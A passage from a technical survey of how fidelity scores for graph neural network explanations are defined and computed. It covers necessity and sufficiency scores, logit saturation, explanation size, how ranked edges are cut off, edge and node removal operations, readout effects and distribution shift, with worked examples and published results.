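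Each score is thus one point on a curve, and the choice of point matters. In the four-node graph from the previous section, A and B together add 3 to the output, C adds 1, and D has no effect. The table shows two node orders, each cut off at three sizes.

| Size | Order A, B, C, D: Fid+ | Fid− | Order C, A, B, D: Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 nodes | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
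| 3 nodes | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

When the explanation contains one node, the order that starts with A has the better Fid+ and the worse Fid−. With two nodes, both comparisons reverse, and with three nodes the orders tie.

### Accuracy, probability and the target class

Yuan and colleagues define each score in two versions. The accuracy version looks only at the predicted class $\hat y$, and the probability version looks at the probability $p_{y}$ of a target class $y$. For $N$ graphs, the two versions of Fid+ are

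$$\mathrm{Fid}^+_{\mathrm{acc}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y(G_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y(G_i\setminus S_i)=y_i]\Big),$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+_{\mathrm{prob}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(p_{y_i}(G_i)-p_{y_i}(G_i\setminus S_i)\Big).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Replacing $G_i\setminus S_i$ with $S_i$ gives the two versions of Fid−.

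The survey is unclear about the target $y_i$. It calls $y_i$ the original prediction but also describes the accuracy version as a change in accuracy, which would require the true label. If $y_i$ is the predicted class, the first indicator is always 1, so the score is the share of graphs whose predicted class changes.

In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) choose the target based on what the user wants to know. They use the true label to study the phenomenon, such as what makes molecules mutagenic, and the predicted class to study the model. The predicted class is therefore the right target for a test of faithfulness.

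Fid+ is the same for the predicted class and the true class when the prediction is correct, but the two scores can have opposite signs when it is wrong. Suppose a binary classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.2, and removing the explanation raises it to 0.7. Fid+ is then 0.5 for the predicted class, whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and −0.5 for the true class. Scoring against the true class therefore penalizes an explanation that correctly identifies the cause of an error.

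Papers also differ in whether they keep the sign of the change. Yuan and colleagues do, so their scores measure how much support for the class is lost and can be negative. In one of their comparisons, SubgraphX had an average Fid− of −0.03 on Graph-SST2, which means that the classifier was, on average, slightly more confident when it received only the selected part of the sentence. In most of their versions of the score, Amara and colleagues take the absolute change for each graph, which measures how closely the subgraph reproduces the original output. If confidence rises by 0.1 on one graph and falls by 0.1 on another, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 0.1.

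### How a confident classifier distorts the scores

A binary classifier converts its logit $z$ into a probability with the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is nearly flat for large $z$. If removing an explanation lowers the logit from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. Fid+ is 4 when measured on the logit, 0.018 when measured on the probability, and 0 in the accuracy version. If the logit instead falls from 2 to −2, also a drop of 4, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12 and the predicted class changes.

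This saturation makes Fid+ look worse and Fid− look better. If the explanation alone gives a logit of 4 instead of 8, half of the logit is missing, yet Fid− computed from probabilities is only 0.018, close to the ideal of 0. Many different subgraphs can therefore appear sufficient for a very confident classifier, while few appear necessary.

The choice of output can also change which explainer scores higher. Suppose a test set has two graphs with logits of 8 and 1. Removing the subgraphs chosen by explainer X changes these to 2 and 1, while removing those chosen by explainer Y changes them to 7 and −1. X has the larger mean drop in the logit (3 against 1.5), but Y has the larger mean drop in probability (0.23 against 0.06). The rankings differ because the logit score weights equal drops in the logit equally, while the probability score gives the most weight to drops near the decision boundary.

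Logits have a different weakness when a network has one output per class. If both logits fall by 4, the logit of the target class suggests a large effect, although the probabilities have not moved. Di Mauro and colleagues also report a margin,

$$z_c-\log\sum_{k\neq c}e^{z_k},$$

which compares the logit $z_c$ of the target class $c$ with the logits of all other classes. The margin equals $\log\big(p_c/(1-p_c)\big)$, so it ignores a shift that all logits share and does not level off when the classifier is confident. Some of their conclusions changed with the output they used.

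Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) warn in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* that logit-based scores become unreliable when comparing explanations of different classifiers, because the classifiers have different output scales. For instance, doubling all of a network's logits would double its logit-based Fid+ without changing any predicted class.

### The size problem

The easiest way to get excellent fidelity scores is to return the whole graph as the explanation. Then $S=G$, so Fid− is exactly 0. Removing the explanation leaves the empty graph, so the accuracy version of Fid+ is 1 whenever the classifier assigns the empty graph to a different class. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) point out in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for GNN explanations, that the full input is a faithful explanation in this sense, and that evaluations must therefore also check size.

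Smaller explanations can benefit from padding too. If a classifier relies on a five-node motif, an explainer that returns the motif and ten irrelevant nodes may score as well as one that returns only the motif. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) notes that fidelity can favour redundant explanations and relies mainly on agreement with human annotations instead. Measuring agreement avoids rewarding padding, but it tests an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the classifier.

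The usual measure of size is sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

$$\mathrm{Sparsity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{|S_i|}{|G_i|}\right).$$

The bars denote the number of nodes or edges, depending on which the explainer selects. A sparsity of 0.7 means that explanations contain 30% of the graph on average. Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing explainers only at the same sparsity. Plotting fidelity against sparsity is more informative because it shows part of the curve that a single cut omits. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) compares explainers at several matched sparsity levels in this way. Rathee and colleagues instead average the scores over cuts at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the ranking.

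Explanations with equal sparsity can still differ in size. The five nodes of a house motif have six edges among them, while five nodes scattered across the graph may have none. An explainer that returns connected subgraphs can therefore keep many more edges than one that scores nodes separately, even when both select five nodes.

### Where to cut the ranking

Amara and colleagues describe three ways to cut a ranking of edges. An experimenter can keep a fixed percentage of the edges, a fixed number (top-k), or every edge whose score exceeds a threshold.

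An explanation that keeps a percentage of the edges grows with the graph, so 30% is 6 edges in a graph of 20 and 60 in a graph of 200. Top-k keeps the same number in both, which suits people, who can take in only so many edges. Amara and colleagues chose top-k for this reason and treated ten edges as a reasonable size. Ten would not suit every dataset. A grammatical parse usually connects ten words with nine edges, so keeping the top ten would return all of an average Graph-SST2 sentence and bring back the size problem.

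When a threshold determines what an explanation includes, the explanation's size depends on how the explainer scales its scores. With a threshold of 0.5, an explainer whose scores are all below 0.5 returns nothing. In one experiment on movie reviews converted into graphs, Rathee and colleagues used each explanation's mean score as the threshold. For GIN classifiers, GNNExplainer's explanations had 410 nodes on average, while those from plain gradients had 156.

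Proszewska and Siddharth select the smallest set of nodes that passes a cumulative importance threshold. They try nine thresholds and keep the one with the best agreement with the ground truth or, where none exists, the best sum of sufficiency and necessity scores. Choosing the threshold this way tends to inflate the results, as does the tuned discount in the previous section.

An experimenter can also use the scores as weights. A hard mask keeps or drops each edge, whereas a soft mask multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. An edge with a weight of 0.6 stays in the explanation at 60% strength and, if the rest of the graph receives the remaining weight, also appears there at 40%. If every edge has a weight of 0.5, the explanation and the rest of the graph are identical, so Fid+ equals Fid−.

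Soft masks also make the scores depend on both the size of the weights and their order. Halving every weight preserves the ranking but gives the classifier a different graph. Yuan and colleagues add that intermediate weights may introduce meaning or noise that was not in the original input. Amara and colleagues test both kinds of mask by keeping the top $k$ edges and either retaining their weights or setting them all to 1.

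### Combining necessity and sufficiency

The two scores can disagree. In one of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons on BA-2motifs, PGExplainer had the best Fid− of all the methods, 0.02 against 0.54 for a random selection, but its Fid+ was 0.11, well below the random selection's 0.49. The subgraphs it chose were almost enough for the prediction, but removing them had only a small effect on it. This can happen when a graph contains several pieces of evidence for the same class and the explanation includes only some of them.

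For users who want both properties, Amara and colleagues propose the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

$$\mathrm{charact}=\frac{w_++w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}^+}+\dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{Fid}^-}}.$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ add up to 1 and set the relative importance of necessity and sufficiency. With equal weights, a Fid+ of 0.8 and a Fid− of 0.1 give

$$\frac{1}{0.5/0.8+0.5/0.9}\approx0.85.$$

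A harmonic mean stays low if either input is low. With a Fid+ of 0.1 and a perfect Fid− of 0, which enters the formula as 1, the score is only 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55. The formula needs inputs between 0 and 1, which only the absolute versions of the scores, not the signed ones, guarantee. It also doesn't penalize large explanations, so the whole graph can still score the maximum of 1.

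The characterization score combines averages over the whole test set, so it can't show how many individual explanations are both necessary and sufficient. Suppose removing the explanation changes the predicted class for half of the graphs, and the explanation alone preserves it for half. The score is 0.5 whether the two halves are the same graphs, in which case half of the explanations have both properties, or have no graphs in common, in which case none do.

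A simpler alternative is to subtract Fid− from Fid+, as Rong, Wang and colleagues (2023) do in *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution* and as *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) also does. For signed scores, the prediction on the full graph cancels out:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+-\mathrm{Fid}^-=f(S)-f(G\setminus S).$$

The difference therefore compares the explanation directly with the rest of the graph. It penalizes imbalance less than the harmonic mean does. Scores of 1 and 0.5 have the same difference as scores of 0.75 and 0.25, but the characterization score is 0.67 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second.

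### What GraphFramEx found

Amara and colleagues applied the characterization score to node classification, in which the network predicts a label for one node of a large graph. They compared twelve explainers, including a random one, on synthetic graphs, ten public datasets and a graph of eBay transactions. Their main classifier was a GCN. For each dataset they explained 100 test nodes, using explanations of 1 to 100 edges, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They ran every comparison with both the true and the predicted class as targets, and with both hard and soft masks.

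Saliency, a plain gradient method, had the best overall characterization score for explanations of ten edges on the ten public datasets, and the best trade-off between that score and computation time. Occlusion did better when the target was the predicted class and the mask was hard, but it was about 10,000 times slower than Saliency because it removes one edge at a time and records the change in the prediction.

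Most methods found sufficient explanations, but few found necessary ones. Only Saliency, Occlusion and a baseline that selects the edges closest to the target node reached a Fid+ above 0.6 in any of the four settings. The task may partly explain this, because a node keeps its own features when an edge mask cuts its connections. If those features already determine the class, almost any set of edges is sufficient and none is necessary.

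Saliency was better than Occlusion at finding necessary explanations, which is surprising because Occlusion measures the effect of removal directly. Redundant edges may explain this. If either of two edges is enough to support a prediction, removing only one changes nothing, so Occlusion gives both a low score even though removing both would change the prediction.

By contrast, the best method on the synthetic graphs was personalised PageRank, which did poorly on the real datasets. It scores edges with random walks that keep returning to the target node, and it does not use the classifier. In the synthetic graphs, a node's label depends on its position in a small motif, so searching near the node is enough to find the motif. Graph classification has no target node, so neither this form of PageRank nor the distance baseline applies to it directly.

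On five of the real datasets, scores generally dropped when the classifier was wrong, and only Saliency still explained wrong predictions well. The mix of correct and wrong predictions can therefore considerably affect how explainers rank. On one of the ten public datasets, the GCN classified only 29% of the nodes correctly.

In the eBay study, GNNExplainer was by far the best method for explaining transactions that the classifier had correctly identified as fraudulent. Amara and colleagues attribute this to its separate scoring of edges and node features, since both carry information about fraud.

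Amara and colleagues left graph classification to future work, and Rathee and colleagues' results on movie reviews are a reason to be cautious about applying that ranking to it. With a GCN, GNNExplainer had a Fid− of 0.56 and a Fid+ of −0.01, while plain gradients had 0.02 and 0.39. Rathee and colleagues suspect that GNNExplainer did poorly because it learns its edge and feature masks together, whereas their test used only the node part of the explanation. The same property may have helped it on eBay's data. With a GIN, the two methods scored about the same, with a Fid− of 0.24 and a Fid+ of 0.32 for GNNExplainer, and 0.25 and 0.31 for gradients.

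### Papers that swap the labels

Some papers use Fid+ and Fid− differently from the definitions above. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) first describes Fid+ as the effect of removing important parts, but its formula for Fid+ measures how often the prediction changes when the classifier receives only the important subgraph. Its formula for Fid− measures the effect of removal. *QGShap* (2025) also uses Fid+ for keeping the most important nodes and Fid− for removing them. Proszewska and Siddharth describe fidelity+ as another name for sufficiency, although the usual Fid+ measures necessity.

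The swap makes good explanations score badly on the characterization score, which Zhang and colleagues copy unchanged from Amara and colleagues. In the example above, removing the good explanation changes 80% of predictions, and keeping only the explanation changes 10%. Under the swapped definitions, Fid+ is 0.1 and Fid− is 0.8, so the characterization score falls from 0.85 to 0.13. A perfect explanation would score 0. The mistake may be only in the printed formulas and not in the code, but a reader who implemented the formulas would rank explainers in almost the reverse order.

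The names and definitions of these measures vary between papers. Rathee and colleagues call the removal score comprehensiveness and the keep-only score sufficiency, so a low "sufficiency" indicates a sufficient explanation. They define sparsity as the entropy of the mask, so sparser explanations have lower values, whereas Yuan and colleagues' measure gives them higher values. *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026) uses "fidelity", without a plus or minus sign, for the share of nodes whose prediction stays the same.

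| Source | Effect of removing the explanation | Effect of keeping only the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Fid+ | Fid− |
| Amara and colleagues | Fid+ | Fid− |
| Rathee and colleagues | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| Zhang and colleagues (formulas) | Fid− | Fid+ |
| *QGShap* | Fid− | Fid+ |

When a paper defines its scores as changes in the prediction, a reader can tell them apart by treating the whole graph as the explanation. The score that is then zero for every graph is the keep-only score, whatever the paper calls it.

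## What removing a node or edge does inside the network

Every score in the previous two sections depends on the classifier's output for a graph with some part removed, such as $f(G\setminus S)$, but this notation doesn't specify what removal involves. Yuan and colleagues define Fid+ with a complementary mask over nodes, edges or node features, but they don't specify the masking operation. An edge carries messages and counts towards the degrees of its two end nodes. A node has features and edges, and it is included in the readout. An experimenter can remove some of these and keep the rest, and the choice can change the score.

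### Two ways to remove an edge

Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish structural deletion from message suppression. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure, including degrees and attention weights. Message suppression keeps the edge in the graph but sets its message to zero, so every other message keeps its weight.

For example, a node averages the messages 3, 6 and 9 from three neighbours, giving each a weight of 1/3, so the result is 6. An experimenter then removes the edges that carry the 3 and the 6. Under structural deletion, the weight of the remaining message rises to 1, so the result is 9. Under message suppression, its weight stays at 1/3, so the result is 3. If the classifier's output for a class rises with this value, the deletion test makes the removed edges look like evidence against the class, while the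 suppression test makes them look like evidence for it.

The same thing happens in a GCN. In the example from the first section, deleting the edges from node $v$ to its two other neighbours raises the weight of the message from $u$ from about 0.35 to 0.5, and the weight of the message $v$ sends to itself from 0.25 to 0.5. Suppressing the messages on those edges changes neither weight. Deletion also lowers the degree of each neighbour that loses its edge to $v$, so the messages that neighbour exchanges with its other neighbours become stronger. In GATv2, deletion raises the attention weights of the remaining neighbours.

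### When the two operations agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give the same output if every layer meets two conditions:

- The aggregator absorbs zeros, meaning that an additional zero message never changes its result. A sum does this. A mean does not, because the zero still counts in the denominator, and a maximum fails when all the other messages are negative.
- The weight of each surviving message does not depend on which other edges are present.

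GIN with sum aggregation meets both conditions, while GCN and GATv2 fail the second.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Neither operation changes the node features, so both runs start from the same states. If the states still match after $l$ layers, every surviving edge carries the same message in both runs, and it has the same weight because the weights do not depend on the removed edges. The suppressed run also contains some zeros, but these do not change the aggregator's output. Every node therefore computes the same state in layer $l+1$. The final states then match, and since neither operation removes any nodes, the readout gives the same prediction.

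The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Consider a contrived layer that multiplies each message by the number of neighbours and then takes the mean. Both conditions fail for this layer, yet both operations give the plain sum of the surviving messages.

For layers that use a sum, Di Mauro and colleagues also derive the size of the gap at a node $v$ in the first layer:

$$\Delta_v=\sum_{u\ \text{surviving}}\big(c'_{uv}-c_{uv}\big)\,\psi(x_u).$$

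Here $c_{uv}$ is the original weight of the message from $u$, $c'_{uv}$ is its weight after deletion, and $\psi(x_u)$ is the message itself. In the example with three neighbours, the gap is $(1-1/3)\cdot9=6$, the difference between 9 and 3. The gap comes entirely from the new weights of the surviving messages.

A large change in the weights can produce a small gap. If two messages have values 1 and −1 and both their weights rise by 2, the changes cancel and the gap is 0, whereas raising the weight of a single message of value 1 by 1 gives a gap of 1. An experimenter therefore can't infer the effect on a score from the degrees alone.

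To confirm that the operations can give different results, Di Mauro and colleagues compared them in untrained networks on a small irregular graph, for every possible set of removed edges. GraphSAGE in the table is another GNN architecture, which they ran with two aggregators.

| Network | Absorbs zeros | Weights independent of other edges | Largest gap in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, sum | Yes | Yes | 0 |
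| GraphSAGE, sum | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| GCN | Yes | No | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | Yes | No | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | No | Yes | 0.410 |

The two GraphSAGE networks share the same weights, so the gap of 0.410 comes from the aggregator alone. These figures are worst cases for random weights and don't show how large the gap typically is in a trained classifier.

### What common software does

Many experimenters use a library's built-in functions and may not know which operation those functions perform. In PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*, an explainer's edge mask multiplies each finished message just before aggregation. A GCN or GATv2 layer has already computed its weights by then, so a mask value of 0 suppresses the message without deleting the edge. If the layer automatically adds messages from a node to itself, their mask value is always 1.

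The library's fidelity scores also work this way. To compute Fid+, *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* inverts the explanation's masks and computes a masked prediction, although the documentation in PyTorch Geometric's source code describes Fid+ as the result of removing the explanation subgraph from the entire graph. The code for the masked prediction, in Debian's copy of *explainer.py*, multiplies the node features by the node mask and passes the edge mask to the message step, without deleting any nodes or edges. A paper that uses this function to score edge explanations of a GCN therefore reports the effect of suppressing messages.

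An explainer's published formula may also differ from its implementation. *GraphSVX* (2021), which introduced an explainer based on Shapley values, describes GNNExplainer as multiplying the adjacency matrix by a mask. If a GCN computes its degrees from the masked matrix, the mask changes the weights of the remaining messages. PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer masks the messages and leaves their weights unchanged.

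An edge can still carry a message after its weight is set to zero. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) compares "hard" removal, which reduces the number of edges and nodes, with "soft" removal, which keeps the whole graph and gives the removed edges a weight of zero. In GINE, a variant of GIN that uses edge features, the network transforms the edge weight and adds it to the neighbour's state, so a weight of zero doesn't remove that state from the message. In the paper's version of GAT, the edge weight is likewise one term in a sum that determines the attention.

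Amara and colleagues ranked explainers by how well the explanation alone preserved the prediction. The top three differed between hard and soft removal on five of six datasets, possibly in part because hard removal drops nodes along with the edges.

### Testing a ranking with the wrong operation

Many explainers also remove edges, at least partially, while they compute their scores. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore asked whether a ranking does better when the test uses the same operation as the explainer. They built two versions of integrated gradients, each with a gate on every arc (one direction of an edge) that moves from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). An arc's score reflects how much the output changes as its gate opens. In the structural version, the gate acts before the network computes degrees or attention weights, so it also affects the weights of other arcs. In the message version, the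 gate multiplies the arc's message after the network has computed the weights.

Suppressing an edge's message and deleting the edge can give different results, because an edge can affect the result even when its message is 0. If a node averages the messages 0, 6 and 9, the result is 5. Suppressing the 0 leaves the average at 5, while deleting its edge raises it to 7.5.

Each version gives a ranking, and Di Mauro and colleagues tested both rankings with both operations. They removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the arcs and computed the area under the resulting drop in the predicted class's logit. A larger area means that the removed arcs had more influence. Three quantities summarise the comparison:

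$$C_S=F_{SS}-F_{MS},\qquad C_M=F_{MM}-F_{SM},\qquad D=C_S+C_M.$$

The first letter of each area $F$ is the operation used to build the ranking, and the second is the operation used in the test, with $S$ for structural deletion and $M$ for message suppression. $C_S$ is positive if the structural ranking does better on the structural test, and $C_M$ is positive if the message ranking does better on the suppression test. The interaction $D$ measures how much the outcome depends on matching the operations. It can be positive even if one ranking does better on both tests, for instance when $C_S=2$ and $C_M=-1$.

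The experiment used nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real, in 22 combinations of dataset and architecture. For each combination, Di Mauro and colleagues trained networks with two, three, four and five layers, using ten random seeds at each depth, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network. Nine combinations used GIN and served as a check on the theory, because the two operations should agree there. The logit areas agreed to within 0.00001, which is consistent with rounding error. Two of the other 13 combinations were excluded because they used Tox21, a molecular dataset on which the classifiers almost always predicted the same class, leaving 11.

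| Dataset | Network | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| SPMotif | GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.497 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| BACE | GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| Reddit-Binary | GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 |
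| MUTAG | GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| BACE | GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |

The interaction is positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and every seed gave a positive value in those ten. In nine of them, each ranking won the test that matched its own operation. The effects can be large. For the GCN on Mutagenicity, the structural ranking led by an area of 0.892 in the structural test. Since the curves cover only half of the arcs, dividing that area by 0.5 gives an average difference in the logit of about 1.8.

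Both exceptions are synthetic datasets. In Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two house motifs, the message ranking did better on both tests. On BA-2motifs, the 95% interval for the interaction ran from −0.561 to 0.064. The interaction was 0.43 with two layers, but −0.18 with three, −0.92 with four and −0.38 with five.

The general pattern is expected, because each version of integrated gradients estimates the effect of its own operation. But it matters when comparing explainers. If one explainer masks messages and another deletes edges, the second may score better on a structural test even when both estimate the effects of their own operations equally well.

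### The output and the unit

Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other outputs, the predicted class's probability and its margin over the other classes. The interaction was positive in nine combinations for the margin and ten for the probability, though not always the same ones. BA-2motifs had a clearly positive interaction on the probability (0.043) but negative averages on the logit and the margin. SPMotif had a positive interaction on the logit but no clear one on the other two outputs.

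The results also depend on whether the test removes one direction of an edge or both. An explainer may score the two arcs of an undirected edge differently. Removing only the arc from $u$ to $v$ stops $v$ from receiving messages from $u$, but $u$ still receives messages from $v$. In a molecule with 20 bonds and 40 arcs, removing half of the arcs could eliminate 10 bonds or cut one direction of all 20. A one-directional bond has no chemical meaning and would not appear in the training data.

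To avoid this, Di Mauro and colleagues also treated each pair of arcs as one bond, scored as the sum of the two arc scores. In all 11 combinations, the interaction was then positive and each ranking won under its own operation. On BA-2motifs the interaction rose from −0.263 to 0.332 (95% interval 0.177 to 0.488), so that exception seems to depend on removing arcs one at a time.

### GNNExplainer gives a less regular picture

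The pattern was much weaker for GNNExplainer. Di Mauro and colleagues again built one ranking with each operation, and each ranking won under its own operation in only 4 of the 11 combinations. For the GCN on BA-MultiShapes, a dataset with several planted shapes, each ranking won under the other operation instead.

One possible reason is that GNNExplainer tunes its mask for sufficiency, whereas a deletion test measures necessity. Another likely reason is that its rankings are unstable. GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, and different starts on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings. The main comparison used 100 optimisation steps, but in a separate trial the rankings had not reliably settled even after 1,600.

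Di Mauro and colleagues scored each ranking from PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer with both deletion and suppression. The logit areas clearly differed in seven of the 11 combinations, with suppression giving the larger area in five and deletion in two. On BA-2motifs, suppression gave the larger area on the logit but the smaller one on the probability. The choice of operation can therefore change the score of a fixed ranking, and experimenters can't correct for this by assuming that one operation always gives higher scores.

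Di Mauro and colleagues don't conclude from these experiments that either operation is correct in general, or that a larger deletion area proves an explanation is better. Structural deletion suits questions about the graph, such as whether the classifier would still call a molecule mutagenic without a certain bond, while message suppression suits questions about how information flows inside a network whose structure stays fixed. When the question doesn't determine which operation to use, they recommend testing with both. In every case, they recommend reporting the operation, the output, the target class and the unit removed.

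Only three combinations used GATv2, all on molecules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of attention from that of the data. The datasets are familiar benchmarks, not a random sample of graph problems, so "10 of 11" does not estimate how often the effect would occur elsewhere. Di Mauro and colleagues added experiments and chose the logit as the main output after discarding an earlier run, but before seeing the results reported here.

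### Deleting, blanking or isolating a node

An experimenter can remove a node in at least three common ways: delete it together with its edges, replace its features with zeros or another baseline, or cut its edges but leave it in the graph. The table shows what each operation changes.

| Operation | Node's own features | Messages passing through the node | Neighbours' degrees | Place in the readout |
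|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the node | Removed | Removed | Fall | Removed |
| Zero its features | Removed | Remain | Unchanged | Remains |
| Cut its edges | Remain | Removed | Fall | Remains |

Published work uses all three. Rong and colleagues delete important nodes and their edges when they compute Fid+. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) introduced SubgraphX, which sets the features of all nodes outside a coalition to zero. In the Dive into Graphs library, the *dig.xgraph.method* documentation lists this setting, "zero_filling", as only the default for SubgraphX, and users can change it to "split".

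A node with zero features still takes part in the computation. Suppose B has zero features in a chain A–B–C. In the first layer, B receives a message from A, and in the second, it passes information about A to C. Deleting B would break this path. Zeroing therefore tests whether the classifier depends on B's own features, while deletion also tests whether it depends on B as a connection.

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, mask a node by replacing its features with the average over the graph and keeping all edges. They prefer this to using the subgraph of the remaining nodes because GNNs are fitted to particular structures and do poorly on isolated fragments. Keeping the edges also means that, in a network with $\ell$ layers, masking a node can affect only the states of nodes within $\ell$ steps. For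 one molecule of 30 atoms, this reduced the number of model runs needed for the exact calculation from about a billion to 7,693. Deleting a node from a GCN's input would affect nodes one step further away, because it also changes the degrees of the node's neighbours, which the GCN uses to scale messages.

Replacing node features with their average has no effect on datasets such as BA-2motifs, where all nodes have identical features. Every node then appears irrelevant, even if the classifier is perfectly accurate. Replacing the features with zeros would usually change the output, but the edges of the motif would still be present. An activation test that starts with every node blanked would therefore give the classifier the complete graph structure before adding the first node.

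*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) treats the masking operation and the baseline as modelling choices and measures some of their effects. On 30 small Mutagenicity molecules, Heidari and Rabusseau computed a classifier's output for every set of masked atoms. The standard deviation of these outputs averaged 0.20 when masked atoms received the mean features, 0.24 when they received zeros, and 6.45 when they received ones. The features encode the atom type, so a row of ones represents an atom of every type at once. Raw changes in output are therefore hard to compare between papers that use different baselines, even for the same network.

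Heidari and Rabusseau also compared node deletion with feature masking on 15 molecules of at most 14 atoms, using a compact model that approximates the classifier's output on partial graphs. The compact model's Shapley values closely matched the exact ones under both operations, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 for masking and 0.989 for deletion. For interactions between pairs of atoms, the similarity was 0.991 for masking and 0.886 for deletion. They attribute the lower figure to changes in the message-passing structure, which make the output less smooth. Each comparison uses the exact values for its own operation, so the results show that deletion is harder to approximate, but not how much the two operations disagree about which atoms matter.

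Cutting all of a node's edges does not fully remove its effect in graph classification, because the readout pools the states of all nodes. The isolated node still computes a state from its own features, and that state enters the prediction. *GraphSVX* isolates nodes in this way because, according to the paper, doing so totally removes their effect on the prediction. This is right for node classification, where an isolated node can no longer send anything to the node under study, but the paper applies the same approach to graph classification.

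### What the readout does with a missing node

Deleting a node can change the prediction even if the node contributes nothing, because the readout then combines fewer node states. For example, if four nodes have final values of 4, 0, 0 and 0 and the readout takes their mean, the output is 1. Deleting one of the zero nodes raises the output to 4/3, even if the other values stay the same. Deleting all three raises it to 4.

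This can reverse the result of a pruning test. A correct ranking removes the three zero nodes first, which gives outputs of 4/3, 2 and 4. If the empty graph has an output of 0, the changes from the original output are 1/3, 1, 3 and 1, and the AUPC is 1.33. A ranking that wrongly removes the important node first gives an output of 0 at every step, so each change is 1 and the AUPC is 1, which is a better score because lower is better.

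| Readout and operation | AUPC, important node removed last | AUPC, important node removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, nodes deleted | 1.33 | 1 |
| Mean, nodes kept with a value of 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Sum, either operation | 1 | 4 |

Keeping the removed nodes in the readout with a value of 0 solves the problem here, as does using a sum as the readout. The activation test also ranks the two orders correctly under deletion, with an AUAC of 2.08 for the correct order and 0.25 for the wrong one. It uses the output itself, whereas AUPC penalises a rise in the output as much as a fall.

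A sum is sensitive to graph size because the constant terms in a network's layers can give every node a nonzero state, even one with no relevant features. If each node adds 0.5 to the output in this way, deleting any node lowers the output by 0.5. With a maximum, deleting a node directly changes the readout only if that node supplied the largest value in some position of the pooled vector.

The readout can also matter when an experimenter removes only edges. Suppose an explanation of a 25-node BA-2motifs graph consists of the six edges of the house. To compute Fid−, the experimenter removes all other edges, which leaves 20 nodes isolated. A mean readout gives each motif node a weight of 1/25 if the isolated nodes stay in the graph, and 1/5 if the software drops them, as hard removal does in *GInX-Eval*. Di Mauro and colleagues keep all nodes, and their proof that deletion and suppression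 agree for GIN relies on this. Dropping the isolated nodes can change Fid− even for a GIN with a sum readout, because the 20 missing nodes no longer add their own states to the sum.

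## Removal creates graphs the classifier was not trained on

A deletion test runs the classifier on partial graphs, but the classifier was trained only on whole ones. If the output changes, the removed part may have contained evidence for the class. But the remaining graph may also be so unlike the training data that the output is a poor measure of that evidence. Both cases can produce the same score. This problem, called distribution shift, is the main objection to deletion scores.

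*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with mutagenic molecules. Suppose a classifier classifies a molecule as mutagenic because of its NO₂ group, and an explainer correctly returns that group, which has only two edges. To compute Fid−, an experimenter runs the classifier on these two edges alone. The training molecules were much larger, so training never determined what the classifier should output for such a fragment. If the output is "not mutagenic", Fid− is high and the correct explanation looks insufficient. Fid+ has a similar weakness, because removing the NO₂ group leaves an atom with a missing bond.

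The output for the fragment shows how the classifier treats a bare NO₂ group, but users usually want to know what it relied on in the whole molecule. Fid− measures that reliance only if the classifier responds to the group in the same way with and without the rest of the molecule.

### Why graphs are especially exposed

Small changes to an image usually leave it close to the training images, because pixel values vary almost continuously. But an edge in a graph is either present or absent, so adding or deleting a single edge can shift the graph far from the training graphs, as Fang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*.

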